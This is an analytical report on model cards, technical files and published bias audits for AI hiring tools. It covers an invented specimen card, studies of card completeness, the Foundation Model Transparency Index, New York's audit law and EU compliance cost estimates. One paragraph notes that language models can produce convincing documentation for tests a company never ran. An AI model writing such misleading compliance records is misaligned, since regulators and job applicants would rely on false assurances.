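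Researchers have published several aids for writing this documentation. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act into questions for the builder of a hiring tool. They wrote the questions with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, but have not yet measured whether the questions improve a file. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches parts of the file with existing standards and ways of checking them. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates, including one for a finished application with sections on deployment, testing and human oversight. A template helps a small company remember every section, but the company still has to run the tests it reports.

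### A specimen card

The company writes the card below for version 1.0 of its shortlisting tool. Like the tool, the details are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Shortlisting tool 1.0, with a cut-off score of 60 out of 100. The results do not apply to any other cut-off. |
| Status | Not released |
| Intended use | Shortlisting written applications for office jobs in Germany, for a recruiter who can open every rejected application |
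| Excluded uses | Rejecting people without human review; promotions and dismissals; video interviews; other countries, until the company has tested the tool there |
| Training data | Past applications to six employers, whose recruiters judged who was qualified. The datasheet gives the years and the labelling instructions. |
| Test data | Past-applicant dataset 1.0: 600 men and 400 women, none of them in the training data |
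| Fairness requirement | The true positive rate for women shall be no more than 5 percentage points below that for men, at a confidence level of 95 percent. |
| Result | Failed. The gap is 10 points, and the tool left 36 of 120 qualified women off the shortlist. |
| Action | The head of product stopped the release. The team read the 36 applications and removed the deduction for employment gaps for all applicants. It will test version 1.1 on new applicants (dataset 2.0). |
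| Limits | Nobody has checked whether the recruiters underrated women. The records do not show ethnicity and include too few disabled applicants for a result. |
| Responsible person | Head of product, with a name and contact address |

A second table gives the results by group, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Men | Women | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% (46 to 54) | 28% (24 to 32) | 22 (16 to 28) |
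| True positive rate | 80% (75 to 85) | 70% (62 to 78) | 10 (0.6 to 19.4) |
| False positive rate | 20% (15 to 25) | 10% (6 to 14) | 10 (4 to 16) |
| Precision | 80% (75 to 85) | 75% (67 to 83) | 5 (−4 to 14) |

The intervals show that the sample can't establish any difference in precision, while the difference in selection rates is far too large to be chance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend intervals for this reason. They also want developers to list the different error rates and explain which ones they prioritized, so that a reader who prefers another measure can find it.

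Version 1.0 never goes on sale, so this card is mainly for the colleagues who decide on the release. When a later version does go on sale, its card should keep a short account of the failure and the repair, even though the sales department will probably want to delete it. A buyer who reads the account learns that the company's test can catch a bad tool, which a list of passes wouldn't show.

### Weak entries and strong ones

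| Fault | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|
| An average without groups | "The tool is 81.6 percent accurate." | "The tool shortlists 80 percent of qualified men and 70 percent of qualified women." |
| A stale version | "We have tested the tool for bias." | "These results are for version 1.0. Version 1.1 has no results yet." |
| A boilerplate limit | "Performance may vary between users." | "We have too few applications from disabled people to know how the tool treats them." |
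| Missing data provenance | "We trained the tool on thousands of real applications." | "Recruiters at six employers decided who was qualified, without common instructions." |

The average in the first row is correct, because the tool makes the right decision on 816 of the 1,000 applicants, but it doesn't show that the tool misses qualified women. Breaking accuracy down by sex wouldn't show this either. The tool decides correctly for 84 percent of women and 80 percent of men, and the women's figure is higher because the tool correctly rejects most of the 280 unqualified women. A card therefore needs separate figures for each group on a measure that tracks the harm, which here is the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects.

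Outdated test results can make a program look worse or better than it is. Mitchell and colleagues' second example model card covers a program that scores how toxic online comments are. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. Someone relying on the old card would reject a program that had improved. The risk to a buyer is greater when a new version is worse but still carries the old card.

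A stated limitation is boilerplate if it would be equally true of any other product. A useful limitation includes an action for the employer to take, such as having a person read every application from a disabled candidate.

A dataset's provenance is often the hardest part to document afterwards. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that public documentation covered the uses of datasets best and their collection and processing worst. If a hiring tool's documentation had this gap, readers wouldn't know who decided which applicants were qualified, and every true positive rate depends on those decisions.

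### Keeping the documents accurate

Most of these faults come from writing the documents at the end, when people have forgotten the details and want to ship. It is better to write each entry when the work happens. The engineer who removes duplicate applications notes how many were removed and why, and the manager who sets the threshold writes down the reasons that day. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) proposes software that reminds data scientists of missing documentation while they write code, and links the documentation to that code.

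The numbers in a model card or technical file should come straight from the test run. A script can count the outcomes, calculate the intervals and fill in the results table, along with the versions of the tool and the dataset. This removes the need to copy figures by hand and prevents anyone from quietly leaving out a bad result. People still write the parts that need judgement, such as excluded uses and limits.

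The company should store the card with the model and give both the same version number. The release software can block the release of a model whose card has a different number. For the tool built on a rented language model, the card also needs the supplier's exact model identifier and the version of the prompt.

Before release, someone outside the team reviews the documents. The reviewer should check the facts rather than the style, by tracing several statements to a log or signed report and recalculating at least one figure from the raw counts. A recruiter who has never seen the tool could also read the card and explain when not to use the tool. If the recruiter gets this wrong, the team should rewrite the entry.

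One document can't serve every reader. Boufaied and colleagues cite earlier research that describes a trade-off between detailed information on fairness and documentation that people can understand. The company can handle this by keeping a confidential file with all the evidence and publishing a two-page card. Each figure on the card should have a reference number that points to its evidence in the file, so that the two stay consistent.

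### Drafting cards automatically

Documentation is slow to write and developers rarely enjoy writing it, so researchers have tried using language models to draft it. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), Liu, Li and colleagues collected 4,829 human-written model cards as a benchmark and built a system that drafts cards from a model's paper and code repository. Two experiments from 2026 show more clearly what such drafts get wrong.

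*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) covers 48 popular models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The researchers' first program rearranged existing cards into Mitchell's format. Although they instructed it to add nothing, they had to correct invented or misread content in 147 of 1,440 sections, about 10 percent. Most of this content was vague, and much of it concerned intended users and ethics, where the program inferred intentions that weren't in the original card. The program also left out some information, typically 4.5 percent of the items in the original.

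A second program wrote new cards from the files in each model's repository. Two language models checked every section against the files the card cited, and a third settled disagreements. By this test, 26 of the 48 cards had no wrong sections, and the other 22 had one to three. About 98 percent of all sections passed.

About 60 percent of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. About 23 percent were inventions, such as a language specialisation that the program inferred from a model's name. The rest involved citations that the checkers couldn't verify, in some cases only because the researchers had cut files to fit the checkers' limits. The sources sometimes contradicted each other. For the language model BLOOM, the configuration file gave a vocabulary size of 250,880, but the paper gave 250,680.

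These results probably overstate how well the method would work for a company like the one in the example. Toma and colleagues deliberately chose models with long, detailed cards, and the most useful input was the models' academic papers, which a commercial hiring tool usually lacks. No person confirmed the checkers' verdicts against the full set of files. A draft can also be accurate but lack important information, and 41 of the 48 drafts had no results for combinations of groups.

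*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on a larger scale, with 2,541 sets of documents about AI models and datasets. Each language model had to fill in a model card or data card from the academic paper alone. The best one filled in 79 percent of the fields in the reference model cards and 70 percent of those in the reference data cards. Averaged over all ten, the drafts covered more than 70 percent of the fields for basic details and performance, but less than half of those for ethics and maintenance. Giving the best language model the code repository and web page as well hardly helped.

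These percentages measure how many fields a model filled in, not how many it got right. Zhang and colleagues used language models to judge quality separately, and more complete cards weren't always better. Language models also wrote the reference cards. Two human experts rated a sample of 100 and gave them average scores of about 4.4 and 3.7 out of 5, so the reference cards have faults too.

Many of the language models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones probably copy figures more reliably. Better models won't solve the deeper problem that a draft can look complete when nobody did the work. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for checking compliance with the AI Act, gives a language model a short description of a system and prompts it to write technical documentation with coherent, realistic details. A company could produce a convincing file in the same way for tests that it never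 ran.

Automatic drafting is safest for rearranging facts the company has already recorded. The drafting program should cite a source for every sentence and write "no information" where it finds none. A person should then check every number and write the sections on excluded uses, harms and limits without an automatic draft, because a plausible guess in those sections is worse than a blank.

### The simplified form for smaller firms

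The European Commission's *Article 11* requires a smaller firm that chooses the simplified technical file to use a form that the Commission has to create. Outside assessment bodies must accept the form, which matters more for medical devices than for hiring tools.

The form may save a firm a good deal of writing but no testing, because it changes only how the firm presents the information. An authority that doubts a one-line answer can ask for the evidence behind it, so a company with 20 staff should keep the same test logs and signed reports as a large one and use the form to summarize them.

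A small firm's customers will also want more than the form. An employer needs results by group and clear instructions to oversee the tool, whatever the size of the company that built it.

### Trade secrets

Vendors have good reasons to withhold some information. A rival could copy the scoring rules, an attacker could use details of the software, and an employer may have supplied its old applications on condition that they stay confidential. Mitchell and colleagues don't expect a model card to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques. Where the training data are secret, they ask only for basic facts, such as how the data divide between groups.

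Vendors also argue that applicants would game a tool they understood. They are partly right, because publishing exact keyword weights would reward people for stuffing their CVs. But telling applicants to list a licence the job requires helps everyone, and if a meaningless phrase raises the score, the vendor should fix the tool rather than hide the fault.

The case for secrecy is weakest for test results. A rival can't rebuild the shortlisting tool from knowing that it selects 70 percent of qualified women, but employers need that figure to choose responsibly between tools, and rejected applicants may need it to decide whether to complain. A vendor allowed to withhold anything it calls a trade secret will be tempted to hide its failures. The public card should therefore include the tool's purpose, results by group, general data sources and known limits, and the confidential file should contain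 the scoring rules and customers' data.

The technical file should be complete even where it contains trade secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities that receive the file to protect those secrets, so a company can disclose its scoring rules to them without making the rules public.

The harder conflict is with the company's own suppliers. Punzi and colleagues examine a hiring tool that uses another firm's language model to read CVs, score applicants and produce the shortlist. The company that sells the tool is responsible for its compliance, but the model's supplier holds much of the evidence. An employer may struggle to oversee a tool that its vendor can't fully explain. Some of this opacity comes from business secrecy and some from the technology, since even an openly available language model is hard to explain. A tool that counts matching keywords is fairly easy to document,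 but it misses meaning.

The AI Act requires a written agreement between the two firms, which gives the company some leverage, though a small vendor will seldom be able to dictate terms to a large AI laboratory. The amended Article 25, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. If the supplier refuses to describe its training data, the file should record the question, the refusal and the company's own test results. If the company cannot show compliance without the missing information, it should use a different model.

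### Privacy

Publishing results by group can expose individuals when the groups are small. Suppose the test data contain two qualified blind applicants, and the card reports that the tool rejected both. A colleague who knows that one of them applied now knows that the tool rejected that person. Removing names doesn't help, because the combination of characteristics identifies the person.

Leaving small groups out of the reported results protects their members' privacy but also hides the people a tool may treat worst. Mitchell and colleagues want results for combinations such as age and sex, which produce these small groups. They suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise, as a possible protection for test data. But in a group of two applicants, enough noise to hide one person would also hide the group's result.

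Before seeing the results, a company can set a minimum size for the groups it publishes results on, for example 20 qualified people. The public card should still list every smaller group by name and mark it "unresolved". The confidential file can hold the counts, with access limited to those who need them. Staff names can be split the same way. Annex IV requires signed test reports, so the file must name the engineers, while the public card needs only one accountable manager and a monitored contact address.

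## What documentation and published audits achieve

Supporters of model cards, technical files and published audits make four claims: developers will complete them, writing them will make developers notice problems, readers will understand and use them, and publication will make firms answerable. The shortlisting company could confirm the first claim by completing every part of its card and still find that no employer opens it. There is far more evidence on the first claim than on the other three because completed documents are much easier to count than changed decisions.

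### Whether developers fill in the documents

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest count, though now several years old. It examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43 percent had a model card, and those models received 90.5 percent of all downloads. This correlation doesn't show that cards increase downloads, because popular models may come from organisations that have staff to write cards.

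A program then searched the 32,111 cards for keywords that mark each section.

| Section | Share of all cards | Share of the 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

An employer choosing a hiring tool would most need the sections on limitations and evaluation, which most cards lacked. The percentages are rough because a keyword search may miss limits that a developer discussed under another heading. The sections that did exist often contained little detail. Test results tended to cover only the test set as a whole, as if the shortlisting company had reported only its 81.6 percent accuracy. Only 8 percent of the sections on uses warned against misuse. Among the most downloaded models, 89 percent of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer,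 such as that the model was not for production use. These disclaimers probably protect the developer more than they help the user. Over time, the share of cards with a training section rose, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections fell.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a later and much smaller count, found the same weaknesses when it rated 100 Hugging Face model cards on 11 topics. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. Many mentioned safety, bias and limitations, but few described them in depth. Evaluation coverage was higher than in the earlier count, which looks like progress, but the two counts used different samples and definitions. The problem also extends beyond Hugging Face. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* examined documentation from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies, and found that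 only 32 percent of it stated when someone should not use the model.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A company that rents a language model depends on what the supplier discloses. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores such disclosures for foundation models, the large general models that other firms build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, has 100 criteria, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use and effects.

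The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each criterion independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could respond before the scores became final.

The average transparency score in the index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and how people use their models. Such large differences suggest that secrecy is mostly a choice. Copyright lawsuits give every company a reason to hide its training data, but IBM met all 34 criteria on resources, while Midjourney and Mistral met none.

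Several gaps would affect the shortlisting company. None of the 13 suppliers adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so a customer can't rule out that a model had memorised the answers. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Six had no public protocol for naming and retiring versions.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, but the 2025 score is only loosely comparable because just 9 of the 100 criteria stayed the same and many became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for describing several of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically optimised. The number of companies submitting their own reports also fell from 14 to 7, and companies that do so score considerably higher. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure.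 AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

A company can score high on the index by disclosing a lot, even if what it discloses is that its model is unfair. The index also covers only public information, and suppliers now share more in private, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). Private disclosure may be enough for a regulator, but a rejected job applicant can't use it. Partnership on AI's review covered 13 suppliers and more than 150 documents (AIhub, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026) and found uneven progress in publishing the effects of models after release.

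### Whether writing makes developers notice problems

An empty box labelled "ethical considerations" might make an engineer think about ethical issues she would otherwise have skipped. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* compared model cards with ordinary GitHub documentation that did not mention model cards. The ordinary documentation explained intended uses about as well as the cards, or better, but rarely covered ethics. This is some indirect evidence that the format prompts people to consider ethics, but cards on Hugging Face rarely covered ethics either. Developers who choose to write a card may also already care more about ethics. Researchers have to assign the form at random to separate its effect from the attitudes of the people who use it.

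A filled-in section is also poor evidence that anyone thought about its subject. Liang and colleagues found that 85 percent of the sections on environmental impact matched the templates of two model-building tools, so software had apparently written them. The developers may never have read them. The same could happen at the shortlisting company, where a script fills in the results table. The script makes the figures reliable, but reporting the 10-point gap will not lead to any change unless someone is required to review it before release.

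Outside scrutiny seems to change what companies do with their documents. Wan and colleagues report that some companies set up internal processes to prepare their transparency reports for the 2024 index. In 2025, after seeing their draft scores, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 criteria on average, which helped raise the average score by 9.71 points. These changes followed directly from the researchers' contact with the companies, so the index very probably caused most of them. But they are changes in disclosure and don't show that an engineer found or fixed a fault.

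### Whether readers find, understand and use the documents

Liang and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether model cards affect users. They chose 42 popular models with no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card of about 600 words for each model, taking about 40 minutes per card. They then compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

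The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, against 2.4 percent for the comparison models. In the second, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 11 to 48 percent), while the comparison models showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch. But by the dates they give, Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after each batch, so it doesn't explain the difference well.

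The researchers decided which models got a card, so this is better causal evidence than any count of existing cards. It is still weak, with one positive result and one null result. Downloads also measure interest rather than understanding. A clear card for the shortlisting tool should deter some customers, such as an employer who wanted to use it for promotions, and judging the card by downloads would wrongly count that as a failure.

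Job applicants are in a worse position than software developers, according to a study of Local Law 144, New York City's bias audit law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students received an hour of training, then spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching websites and job listings for the required audits and notices, as an applicant might. They described the search as difficult and frustrating. Some audits were in website footers, and others were in lists of careers questions or among privacy notices and diversity reports. Only 31 percent of the documents they flagged as possible audits were audits.

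Part of the frustration came from looking for documents that didn't exist, and the researchers had told the students to flag anything plausible. The contents of the audits are clearer evidence. The researchers obtained 13 audit reports and judged that none explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. The reports typically contained tables of selection rates and impact ratios. They had no comparable figures for human recruiters, which no law requires employers to publish, so an applicant who sees an impact ratio of 0.85 can't tell whether human recruiters would be worse.

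Experts also miss published information. When Wan and colleagues compared their searches with the AI agent's, the agent had found extra information on an average of 13 criteria per company, and the team on 8. The agent also returned irrelevant material that took expertise to reject, so an ordinary buyer couldn't rely on it alone. If a specialist team can overlook that much, publishing a fact somewhere on a company's website doesn't mean most people can find it.

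### New York City's test of published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available test of whether publication makes firms accountable, because it applies to real employers and carries a penalty. *Null Compliance* covers 391 employers in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. Only 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results apply more to professional jobs than to jobs in shops or warehouses. The students who collected the data didn't apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

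An employer could lawfully publish nothing, so the 5 percent figure is not a compliance rate. Even so, these figures are often taken as proof that employers ignored the law. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who called the law "absolutely toothless" and was not surprised by "such low levels of compliance".

Whether the law applies depends on how much weight an employer gives to a tool's output. An employer that interviews whoever gets the 50 highest scores from a shortlisting tool must publish an audit, but one that gives the same tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight does not have to. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

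An employer may have published no audit because it uses no tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, doesn't know about the law, is still looking for an auditor, or is hiding a bad result. The researchers call this situation, in which the public can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law, "null compliance". It also means nobody can learn whether the law has reduced discrimination, since nobody knows how many tools the law covers.

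### Why the published results look so good

The published audits in the study contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Selective publication is a more likely explanation than unbiased tools. In a companion study by some of the same researchers, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This isn't proof, because auditors have a commercial interest in saying that tools need auditing. But one employer in the city took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers could not establish why.

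The law gives employers a reason to behave this way. A customer of the shortlisting tool that receives an audit with the example's impact ratio of 0.56 can legally keep using the tool, because the law has no pass mark, but it must publish a number that a rejected applicant could use in court. If it stays silent, it risks a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case could cost far more, so a cautious lawyer might prefer the fine. The federal government has since retreated from disparate impact, which removes part of that threat, but applicants can still sue.

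City rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and the published audits omitted a fifth of their impact ratios for this reason. Most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups. A minimum size makes statistical sense, but it means that applicants from the excluded groups learn nothing from the audit.

More audits have appeared since. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 in the first six months. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 by early November 2024 and describe extensive difficulties in finding them. Some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search. The city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024)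 points out, so the audits are also hard to compare.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This approach is poorly suited to hiring tools because applicants seldom know that a tool rejected them or whether the law covers that tool. *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints as of its publication.

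In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". When auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

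None of the 17 potential violations has been tested in court. Still, the large difference suggests that the department missed problems visible in public documents. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Unlike a published audit, a demonstration could show how much weight an employer gives to a score.

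Some evidence suggests that the law changed behaviour without any fines. One employer told the researchers that it used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law. *Null Compliance* considers this the most likely way for the law to work, by making employers stop, measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. The employer's statement is stronger evidence than a correlation because it names the law as the cause, but it is a single unverified statement. Dropping the tools also doesn't necessarily help applicants, because the employer's human recruiters may discriminate more than the tools did.

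### Whether paperwork shields firms

Critics of documentation duties say the documents protect firms more than applicants. A firm can write a card, post an audit and cite both in response to complaints without changing its product. New York's law allows this, since an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.56 can comply in full and keep using it. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

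Experience in other fields supports the critics. *Null Compliance* cites studies of air pollution that found false data from both companies and their outside auditors. It also cites hiring research in which equal opportunity and diversity statements reduced applications from minority candidates, or encouraged them to reveal their background to employers who then discriminated against them. Reassuring documents can therefore do harm when an organization's practices don't match them.

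Defenders reply that regulators, courts and buyers can't act without records. If the shortlisting company keeps no counts, a rejected applicant can't show that it missed 36 of 120 qualified women, and an employer can't compare the company with a rival. Without published audits to recheck, the Comptroller couldn't have shown that the department had missed problems. Firms with no duty to measure also have an incentive not to test.

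Records are necessary, as their defenders say, but this doesn't justify every document. A useful record contains facts that could count against the company that wrote it. The specimen card does, because it includes a failed test and the name of a responsible manager. A page about the company's commitment to fairness gives applicants and regulators nothing they could use, and the company could publish it whatever its tool did.

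Better rules could also make it harder for employers to use paperwork to avoid scrutiny. *Null Compliance* proposes covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use the score, and collecting audits in one public place in a consistent format. It also suggests a minimum impact ratio, which would give the law a clear consequence. Companies can manipulate the ratio, though, so audits should also report true positive rates where reliable labels exist. Another option is a safe harbour, which protects firms from being sued over what they publish. More firms would then publish bad results, but rejected applicants would lose some of their best evidence. Limiting the protection to firms that fix the problem by a set deadline seems a reasonable compromise.

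### What the more successful cases share

Documentation seems to work better when readers have the power to demand more, when the documents follow a standard format, and when a bad or missing document has consequences.

| Case | Reader with power | Standard format | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face cards | None | A template that developers may ignore | None | 17 percent had a section on limitations in 2022 |
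| Transparency Index | Researchers who publish scores but can't compel answers | 100 criteria | A low public score | Many new disclosures, but half as many companies submitted reports in 2025 |
| Local Law 144 | A city department that waited for complaints | Required ratios, but no common place to publish them | Fines that employers had little reason to expect | 18 audits from 391 employers |
| Comptroller's review | A state auditor examining a city department | The same 32 companies' audits, checked twice | Public criticism | The department agreed to most of the recommendations |

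These four cases differ in too many other ways to prove that the conditions cause success. A causal link is plausible, though, because each missing condition gives firms an obvious way to avoid scrutiny. Companies that disliked the index could decline to take part, and employers that disliked the New York law could decide that it didn't cover them.

The technical file under the EU AI Act is designed to meet all three conditions. Authorities can demand it, Annex IV sets out its contents, and violations can lead to fines. For hiring tools the duty starts only in December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. Until then, the reader with the most power over the shortlisting company is probably a large customer. An employer can require every vendor to report true positive rates for men and women in the same format, and can penalize a vendor that doesn't by immediately choosing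 another product.

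## What official estimates say compliance costs

A *compliance cost* is the labour, purchases and delay that an obligation causes, beyond what the firm would have done anyway. The EU AI Act's duties for hiring tools start only in December 2027, so the official figures are modelled from assumptions about how many hours the work takes and what an hour costs.

Many of the figures come from one document, the European Commission's 2021 *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone produced it for the Commission. Its best-known result is that compliance costs about 17 percent of the price of an AI system.

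### How the contractors built the estimate

The contractors used the standard cost model, a method for pricing red tape that originated in the Netherlands. It works as follows:

1. The analyst lists the activities that each requirement demands, such as reading the rule, checking data or holding a meeting.
2. A table from the German government gives the minutes for each activity at different levels of complexity.
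3. The analyst multiplies the minutes by an hourly wage. The contractors used €32, the EU average for the information and communication sector.
4. The analyst adds purchases and extra staff.

The contractors applied this to an imaginary AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Hours | Labour for those hours | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | None | €2,763 |
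| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 for a twentieth of a data officer's time | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | None | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time; €500 for software | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €3,200 for a twentieth of a data scientist's time; €5,000 for security tests | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

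Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from extra staff and purchases, for which the contractors used round numbers, so the total is less precise than the minutes make it look. The contractors also call the €29,277 an annual cost, but to estimate the cost to the whole economy they multiply it by the number of systems customers buy each year, which treats it as a one-time cost for each new system. Someone who budgets €29,277 a year for five years would get five times the total that the contractors' projection implies.

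Firms would do part of this work without a law, so that part is not a compliance cost. The contractors had no direct data on its size. They ranked 17 industries by how intensively they use data, then assumed that the top one, information technology, already does half the work and that the others would largely catch up by 2025. This reduces the average cost for 2025 by 36 percent, to €18,629, or 11 percent of the system's price. For 2020, the same method reduces the cost by only 9 percent, to about €26,500. Much of the larger reduction for 2025 comes from firms learning the new rules, so €18,629 is a poor measure of what the law would make them spend.

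As an information technology firm, the shortlisting company would get the full 50 percent reduction and pay about €14,600. That seems optimistic for fairness work, since few of the AI practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed wrote fairness requirements.

### Where the bias checks are

The contractors put most of the bias work under training data. The step that includes correcting bias takes six and a half hours and costs €208. It also covers stating whether the system keeps learning after release.

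Some other steps also include fairness work. The contractors allow 5 hours for making sure that the training data are accurate, representative and unbiased, 3 for collecting a broad enough dataset, and 28 for all testing. They also allow 11 hours for telling users about accuracy, fairness and conditions of use, and 25 for telling them about effects on safety and fundamental rights. All six steps together take 78 hours and cost €2,504, less than a tenth of the total, and much of that time goes on accuracy and safety.

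The shortlisting company would need far more. Its release test alone needs about 5,360 applicants whom someone has judged qualified or unqualified. Even at three minutes each, labelling them would take an assessor 268 hours. The company might already have some of those judgements, but it would still have to check them.

The study includes no money for buying data either. Its summary table lists €500 for additional data, but the only €500 in the five detailed tables is for oversight software. The steps in the training data table add up to 4,700.5 minutes, but the printed total is 5,180.5. Correcting the total would lower the estimate by €256, which matters little compared with the missing labels.

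Companies told the contractors that regulators should assess a system's results instead of its training data, partly because representative data don't guarantee fair decisions. The final Act covers both, but the study doesn't give a separate cost estimate for testing results for fairness.

### Assessment and quality management

The €29,277 covers meeting the requirements, but proving compliance to an outside body costs extra. The contractors estimated €23,000 for a system that needs a new assessment, including €18,200 for the assessor at €300 to €400 an hour. If the product already goes through a safety assessment, as a medical device does, some of the work overlaps and the cost falls to €16,800. These figures are at the low end of comparable schemes. A basic French security certificate for software costs €25,000 to €35,000, and a Dutch one averages €40,000.

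A hiring tool needs no outside assessment under the final Act, so the company would avoid the assessor's fee, but it would still have to write the technical file. The contractors estimated that this would take 150 hours and cost €4,800, a figure they took from the paperwork for a laptop.

A quality management system costs much more. The contractors' figures come from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described a medical device company with 100 employees and one product. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the contractors' workshop considered his figures the most realistic.

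| | Company without a quality system | Company upgrading an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the system | €80,100 to €160,100 | €5,380 |
| Training staff | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550 to €65,100 | €32,550 to €65,100 |
| Setting up information security | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Outside audit of information security | €32,550 | €32,550 |
| Documenting the system | €3,200 | €3,200 |
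| Documenting one product | €10,000 to €30,000 | €10,000 to €30,000 |
| Outside review of the product | €3,000 to €7,500 | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| Total to set up | €193,000 to €330,050 | €117,750 to €174,800 |
| Each year afterwards | €71,400 | €71,400 |

The two column headings in the published table are swapped, so compliance appears to cost more for companies that already have a quality system. The last row is also doubtful. It consists of €9,000 for an audit and €62,400 for a full-time employee to maintain the system. According to the study's text, a company with an existing system already pays for that maintenance, but the table includes it again.

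The shortlisting company assesses itself, so it can leave out the outside audits and reviews. If it had 100 employees and no quality system, its set-up cost would fall to between €124,900 and €224,900, followed by €62,400 a year. This is still several times the cost of the five requirements. Adding the two estimates together would count some of the documentation twice.

### Why small firms pay more for each employee

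Some costs, such as training, grow with the number of staff, while others, such as reading the law, don't. The contractors assumed that half of most set-up and outside audit costs are fixed and that the other half rises in proportion to staff numbers. They treated the annual audit as entirely fixed, and in their totals the cost of the full-time employee is fixed too. The table applies their formula to three firms without a quality system and includes outside audits and the first year of maintenance.

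| Employees | Cost in the first year | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | €187,000 to €269,000 | €9,300 to €13,400 |
| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | €4,300 to €6,400 |
| 100 | €264,400 to €401,450 | €2,600 to €4,000 |

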